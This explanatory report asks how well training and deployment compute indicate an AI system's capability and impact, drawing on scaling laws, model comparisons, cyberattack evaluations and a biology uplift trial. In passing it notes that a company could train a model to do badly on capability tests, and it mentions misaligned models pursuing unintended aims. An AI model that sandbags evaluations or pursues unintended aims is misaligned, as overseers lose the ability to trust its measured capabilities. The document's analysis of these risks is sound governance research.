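# Compute as an indicator of an AI system's impact, in development and in deployment

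## What does it mean to say that compute indicates an AI system's potential impact?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through this input. A government can count the compute on its territory, subsidise it, or restrict who may buy it. One reason to do this is that the amount of compute behind a system gives some idea of how much impact the system could have. Systems that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and those that take more compute to run tend to have more users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives this link between compute and impact as one of its two main reasons for governing AI through compute.

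### Operations, chips and weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes two senses of "compute". It can mean calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. It can also mean the specialised chips that do the calculating, measured by their speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert one measure to the other. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so it could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. In practice it would need more chips, since they seldom reach their rated speed.

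Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. A computer repeatedly passes examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers start with pre-training on a large, varied collection of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine the model in post-training, using narrower examples and rewards for good answers.

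Training compute is the total number of operations in pre-training and post-training, though some authors count only pre-training. Heim and Koessler do so partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added only about 1% to the total when they wrote. That reason may not last, because according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when systems are used.

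Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with this file and suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference. During inference, the model takes in a user's request and produces an answer one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training used, but a popular model answers millions of people, with many copies running at once. Its deployment compute is the total compute used across all those users and copies.

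Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI. Data are the examples from which a model learns, algorithms are the instructions that determine the network's structure and how it is trained, and compute carries out those instructions on the data. Sastry and colleagues add human skill, which all three require. Better algorithms can partly replace compute. The researchers who developed the transformer, the network design used in most of today's leading models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors, but their design got considerably more capability from both. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

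### The claim, word by word

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, civil society and industry, wrote that, all else equal, the quantity of compute is "one of the most reliable indicators of the potential impact of a system", in both development and deployment. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in how governments regulate large models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy, and add that no author necessarily endorses every statement in it.

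The claim that more compute indicates greater potential impact holds "all else equal", meaning for models of the same broad kind, built with the same generation of algorithms and comparable data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Ranking it against a chatbot by compute alone would badly underrate it. Comparing models from different years is also unreliable, because algorithms improve and the same number of operations later produces a better model. The claim is therefore safest for general-purpose models of roughly the same date.

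An AI system's potential impact is what it could do, as distinct from what actually happens. Suppose two laboratories train models with the same amount of compute, and one sells access to the public while the other never releases its model. The actual impacts may differ even though the training compute is the same. Heim and Koessler note that the harm a given capability does depends on factors outside the model, including whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Training compute measures none of these. A claim about potential impact is also harder to refute than one about actual impact, since a large model that has changed little so far might still change more later. A fair test needs some independent measure of what the model could do, such as its performance on a set of tasks.

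Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment of AI to bring more impact, "both beneficial and harmful". The same model may help a chemist find a drug and a criminal write malware. Much of the later writing focuses on risk, because regulators mostly ask about that, but the claim that compute indicates risk needs more caution. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that training compute does not track every risk from AI and does not show precisely how harmful a model may be. If more compute means more impact, a government that gives chips to medical researchers can hope for more benefit from their work, and a government that restricts chips gives up some benefits as well as preventing some harm.

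The last phrase to explain is "one of the most reliable". Heim and Koessler compared training compute with other measures a regulator might use, and rated each on several features. The ratings are the two experts' initial judgments and aren't based on a statistical test. Their ratings for four of the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
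|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Direct estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Other measures correlate more closely with impact than compute does. Compute's advantage is that a developer can calculate it before the run begins and an outsider can check it afterwards without seeing the model. By contrast, a company can pick flattering capability tests or train a model to do badly on them. Experts can also estimate risk in advance, but Heim and Koessler think this is very hard to do well for such a new technology. Calling compute "reliable" is therefore easier to defend if the word means hard to get wrong and hard to fake than if it means closely tied to the outcome. Heim and Koessler also call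 training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk", where a proxy is an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure. Heim is an author of both works, and the two descriptions are compatible, since a crude measure can still be among the best available. But the second is the more cautious guide to how far to rely on compute.

### Two chains

The claim that compute indicates an AI system's potential impact combines two arguments that rest on different evidence. The development argument is that more training compute makes a system more capable, and that a more capable system can have larger consequences. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, support the first step. The deployment argument is that more deployment compute lets a model serve more people and tasks, which can also lead to larger consequences. Sastry and colleagues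 acknowledge in a footnote that this argument is less clear-cut than the relation between training compute and capability.

Every link loses some information. Heim and Koessler divide the development chain more finely, from compute to prediction error, from error to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk, and stress that none of the three correlations is perfect. These losses compound. If each link had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and the errors at each were independent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as a more indirect one.

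The chains also overlap. A more capable model attracts more users, so training compute has some effect on reach. A model with more parameters needs more operations for each token, so a rise in deployment compute may mean more users or only a larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that the boundary between training and inference will become unreliable for governance as inference compute and cheap adaptation of finished models both become more powerful. The claim that compute indicates potential impact dates from early 2024, when it was easier to assume that a model's capability was fixed in training and that deployment only made it available to more people.

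### Why a lever also needs control

Compute is useful to a government only if it is linked to AI's impact and the government can measure and influence it. Researchers' talent matters a great deal to what AI can do, but governments cannot measure it well, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may direct it. An inspector could accurately count the desks in every AI company, but would learn nothing about the models.

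Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is practical to monitor and control. Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw a lot of power. One cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever possesses them can disconnect a user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or dataset. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few companies control key steps in their supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. The cloud companies that rent out finished chips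 are much less concentrated, below the level at which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated. Control could also weaken at the user's end, because techniques for spreading training and inference over many sites have already reduced some developers' dependence on large central facilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Cause and sign

An indicator may cause what it indicates or only accompany it, as a thermometer reading accompanies a fever. If compute is a cause of impact, a government that withholds it can expect less impact. If compute is only a sign, the government can monitor it to learn where to look, but limiting it would not reduce impact by itself.

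In development, compute is largely a cause of a model's capability. Heim and Koessler argue that with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute will generally get a less capable model, and so cannot stay below a compute threshold without giving up capability. Experiments that vary compute while holding the method fixed test this directly. Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence, since the firms with the largest clusters may also have the best-paid researchers and the most data, which may explain some of the difference between large and small models. Algorithms also affect capability, and a developer who cannot get chips can still work on them, so a cap on compute is likely to become less effective as methods improve.

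In deployment, compute is partly a sign of a model's reach and partly a cause of it. A company rents chips to serve the people who want to use its model, so the amount of compute mostly follows demand. Compute becomes a cause when chips are scarce, because a company without enough of them has to turn customers away or serve them a smaller model. Even then, a limit on chips affects only users who depend on that company's supply, and those who can download the weights may have chips of their own.

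Some policies need compute to be a cause of impact, while others only need it to be a sign of impact. Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility, such as a duty to report large training runs, works as long as compute is a good sign of impact, whether or not it is a cause. Allocation and enforcement, such as subsidised chips for universities or a physical limit on how many chips can work together, depend on compute being a cause. They also separate measuring hardware from classifying a model by its training compute. A law can do the latter without regulating chips, for example by requiring safety tests of every model trained with more than a certain number of operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports roughly this use of compute thresholds, saying that they may help pick out models for scrutiny but should not determine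 whether a risky activity may go ahead.

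## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

The development argument holds only if extra operations in training lower a model's prediction error and a lower error lets the model do more. Controlled experiments support the first claim well. The second is true on average, but models with the same training compute differ widely in what they can do, and as training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

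### Counting the operations in a training run

Two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute of a language model. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

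Meta, for example, published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly 4,000 A100 chips running at their full rated speed would need a year to perform that many operations.

The formula covers pre-training only. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

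### What ten times the compute does to the error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^2, or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to learn how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. One of their methods was to fit a formula for the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected its constants:

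L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The 1.817 is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible error. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text.

If a developer gets ten times the compute and divides it optimally, the model has about 3.3 times the parameters and trains on 3.1 times the tokens. The two terms that make up the reducible error then fall by the same proportion. That error falls as compute to the power of −0.178, where 0.178 is (0.348 × 0.366) / (0.348 + 0.366). Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, which removes about a third of it. Halving the error takes about fifty times the compute.

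The change in the total loss looks much smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for a model trained with ten times the compute. This is equivalent to reducing the model's uncertainty about the next token from a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.8.

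Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they read 240 training runs off a chart, inferring each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too far, and one of them later confirmed that their fitting software had also stopped too early because it averaged errors it should have summed. Stopping early produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

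The correction substantially changes how to divide compute between model size and training data. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found this advice robust to changes in the original analysis. The correction has much less effect on the predicted benefit of extra compute. Ten times the compute leaves 70% of the reducible error with the original constants and 66% with the corrected ones.

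Scaling laws are good evidence that error falls with compute over the range researchers have tested, but poor evidence of exactly what a run hundreds of times larger would achieve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the scaling-law formula to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended these rival fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in an artificial data set, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

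### Smooth error and sudden abilities

People use models to complete tasks, and a task can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy for a model while the loss falls only slowly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. The paper called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, compute is a poor guide to what models just larger than any tested so far can do, and those are the models for which regulators most need a guide.

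In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-digit answer earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% per digit, 60% of the time. Accuracy per digit rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, the improvement was much smoother.

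*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar S-shaped curve in its statistical model of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's score stays near the floor while its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, climbs when the two are close, and flattens as it nears 100%. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found the lower part of such a curve on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Most models below 10^24 FLOP scored about as well as random guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems,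 it rose by about 17 points, with more scatter.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation accounts for much of the suddenness, but it is of limited use to a regulator. A program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing score matters most. Partial credit gives early warning only if somebody has picked the right component skills and measured them in smaller models. People have to test a model to find out whether a particular ability has become usable, because they can't tell from its training compute.

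### Models from the same family

Developers often train several sizes of a model by nearly the same method, and comparing these is fairer than comparing unrelated models. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Meta's Llama 3.1 models all trained on roughly the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 115 on the index. The 70-billion model, trained with about nine times as much compute, scores 125. The 405-billion model used about six times the compute of the 70-billion model but scores only 129.

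More compute gave a better model at both steps, though improvement appeared to slow at the second. The slowdown is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest model runs from 104 to 121. Meta's older Llama 2 family includes an exception to the usual order, with the 34-billion-parameter model scoring a point below the 13-billion one.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a personal newsletter, used eight Llama 3 models to estimate what GPT-4.5 should gain from having ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate. This is weaker support for compute than it looks. OpenAI released the two models almost two years apart, and training methods improved in between. A model with ten times the compute and two years of better methods should have clearly beaten an estimate based on compute alone.

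Size can be a misleading guide to what models from different families can do. Microsoft's Phi-4, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, has about a thirtieth as many parameters (14 billion) but scores slightly higher, at 131.

### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether leading companies owe their position to compute or to methods that their rivals lack. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, corrected it for guessing, and estimated training compute with the 6 × N × D formula. They then fitted this regression:

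ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in ordinary scores, which suits benchmark data. The period effect captures improvements in method across the industry, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

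Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so ten times the compute would raise its odds to 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%. A model at 80% would rise to about 90%. The standard error is 0.19, so the 95% interval for the model that starts at 50% runs from about 60% to 76%.

Compute seems to matter less among the largest models. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into halves by training compute. Ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half, enough to take a model from 50% to 61%. Returns may really diminish at this scale, or the compute figures for the largest models may be too rough. Random errors in such figures tend to make the relation look weaker than it is. Either way, the average slope of 0.79 should probably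 be reduced somewhat before it is applied to frontier models.

### Why compute explains 32% in one calculation and 88% in another

Mertens and colleagues report that training compute explains 32% of the differences between models and, on a different measure, 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

The 32% is the share of variance in scores across all 809 models that is associated with differences in compute. Developer effects account for 14% and period effects for about 7%, while the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues calculate these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Among models from major developers alone, compute's share is 45%.

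The frontier figure is compute's share of the sum of a single top model's terms in the fitted formula. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds in the formula. The actual gain in log-odds, from a score of 30% to one of 85%, was 2.5. Methods shared across the industry added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

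Training compute alone lets someone guess with moderate success which of two models on the list is better, and it explains most of why the best model of early 2025 beat the best of 2023. A regulator who uses compute to sort models is doing something closer to guessing between two models than to explaining progress over time, so the 32% is the more relevant figure.

This result may understate how closely compute tracks scores, however. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of a smaller number of base models, and Mertens and colleagues give each version the token count of its base. Two versions of the same base therefore have the same recorded compute, so compute cannot explain any difference between their scores. A sample limited to models trained from scratch would probably show a closer link.

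Even so, models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in capability. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, the factor is 186. A factor of 41 corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds, the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. So when one company trains two models in the same period, the one trained with a tenth of the compute can still do better.

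### Weak points in the compute figures

Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models. For these, Mertens and colleagues use estimates from LifeArchitect, a website that compiles such figures, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution of extra compute since Llama 2 70B would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain of 2.5.

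Mertens and colleagues also repeat the analysis without LifeArchitect's figures for closed models, and conclude that compute is still the main factor at the frontier. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP by counting all 671 billion of its parameters. But this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token, and counting only those gives 10^24.5. At the study's slope of 0.79, the extra compute since Llama 2 70B would then add about 0.5 to the log-odds instead of 1.5. The actual gain was 1.8, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the advance. This is a rough check, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the slope, but it makes the frontier result depend more on the uncertain figure for GPT-4.5.

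Relying on one main benchmark is a smaller concern. On MATH Level 5, compute's share of the top model's performance is 75% in the earliest period and 73% in the latest. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so another test would put models in a similar order. It warns that the correlation is partly due to comparing models of very different ages, which fall in much the same order on almost any test.

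The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use when answering. When they include the ten models, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute, though it remains the largest factor.

### How fast better methods loosen the link

Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from about 3 times to 60 times, mainly because researchers measure different things.

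| What falls | Fall per year | FLOP needed after two years, if it took 10^26 at first |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Training compute for a given capability, estimated from frontier models up to 2025 | About 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Lowest training compute yet to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 4 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^22 |

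The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers only pre-training and so leaves out the gains from newer forms of post-training. Mertens and colleagues' period effect gives a similar rate, about 3.5 times a year. That is a 7.5-fold improvement between their earliest and latest periods, although all of it occurred by the middle period.

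Ho, Denain and colleagues reach the figure of 6 by assuming that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. They first estimate k from three families of Llama models, each built with one method at several sizes, and get an average of 0.168. They then calculate b for frontier models and find that it rises by 0.297 a year. A year's progress in methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The estimate is fragile because it depends so much on k. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using k from the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

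The highest estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls measure how fast others catch up. One is calculated by comparing the first model to reach a certain score with the later model that matched it using the least training compute. Catching up is easier than leading, since later developers know that the score is possible and can train on text written by stronger models. Newer models also tend to be better prepared for the benchmarks in use, and some use more compute on each answer. Because the method picks the model with the least training compute at each score, any underestimate of a model's training compute will exaggerate the trend.

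Some of the apparent saving is compute that was already used to train another model. Mertens and colleagues find that among major developers the smallest amount of training compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell fifty-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller network to imitate it. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan UL2 used. Minitron 4B needed so little compute only because the larger model already existed. Its low compute is still the relevant number for judging which developers could build such a model today, provided they have access to a larger model to copy.

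Ho, Denain and colleagues' results also suggest a smaller role for compute at the frontier than Mertens and colleagues find. They estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and that better methods alone would raise it by about 0.3, slightly more than half of the total. Some of the difference is probably because Ho, Denain and colleagues include reasoning models in their frontier, and because Mertens and colleagues use a high compute figure for GPT-4.5.

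### A better model with less training compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4.5 scores 138, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Previous GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

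Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Around September 2024, developers found methods for training reasoning models that made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

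OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI therefore expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had reached the same score three months before Grok 4, and GPT-5 passed it a month after Grok 4. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. Part of that advantage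 comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

Training compute figures also leave out much of the compute used in development. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and says that the total for developing GPT-5, the better model, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. But a company's experiments contribute to many models, and there is no obvious way to assign a share to each.

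### The newest closed models

There appears to be no public estimate, in FLOP, of the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, only a rough chip count is public. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Calculating the FLOP also requires the length of the run and the speed the chips reached in practice. If each chip managed a hypothetical 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 of them would do 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and twice that in 200. LifeArchitect's page on the model, *GPT 6*, makes its parameter and token estimates available only to paying clients.

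Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm. Estimating compute from performance would not help. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes using benchmark scores to find models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP, because developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate. This is a sensible way to list large models, but a compute estimate based on a model's score can't also be evidence that compute predicts scores.

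## Does a more capable model have more impact?

The second step of the development argument links a model's capabilities to its impact. Heim and Koessler describe two such links. First, a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Second, people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it for more important work, so its mistakes do more harm. For example, thousands of hospitals might adopt a model that writes good medical notes, while few would adopt one that writes poor notes, so any bias in the better model would affect far more patients.

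In a footnote, however, Heim and Koessler add that the risk from failures falls as models become more accurate, more robust and harder to trick. They think a lack of data makes it impossible to say whether this outweighs the effect of wider use. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one. The number of failures would rise by half if people gave it three times as many tasks, but fall by a quarter if they gave it only one and a half times as many. The harm from each failure may change too, since people tend to trust a better model with more serious work.

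Wider use and fewer failures both increase a model's benefits. The case that capability raises a model's total impact is therefore stronger than the case that it raises the harm from accidents.

### What survives three imperfect links

Each step in the reasoning from compute to risk has exceptions. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these tasks, even larger models did better again.

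In the earlier illustration, a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 at each of three links produced a correlation of about 0.5 between compute and risk, which makes compute only a limited guide to risk. If both followed bell curves, then in a random pair of models, the one with more compute would be the riskier about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. A regulator who examined the tenth of models with the most compute would find about a third of the riskiest tenth.

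The illustration also assumes that compute affects risk in no other way. But a company that can afford a huge training run can often also afford to serve many customers, which would strengthen the relationship between compute and impact. It may also spend more on safety, which would weaken the relationship between compute and risk. No one appears to have measured the last link well enough to replace the 0.8 with a real figure.

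### Simulated cyberattacks

Harmful use is easiest to test in cybersecurity, where researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

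A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, which no model had completed before.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the first two models to finish the 32-step attack, also led on AISI's shorter, expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of these tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

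Models' skill at cyberattacks also seems to grow at about the same rate as their skill at ordinary software work. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using results from METR, a research non-profit. One would expect similar rates if developers cannot easily improve a model's useful programming skills without improving its harmful ones.

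These tests measure what a model can do against an easy target. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the tests don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, gives some evidence on harder targets. It found that OpenAI's newer model consistently discovered and exploited serious vulnerabilities, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If a lack of stealth is what limits an attacker, a model that improves only on other skills may add little to the damage.

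Defenders use these models too, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. More capability could therefore mean more attacks, better defences or both. The results also don't show how attacking skill relates to compute, because there are no public figures for the models' training compute.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker effect. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.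 Participants received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work, which modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without them. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

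Other results suggest some benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

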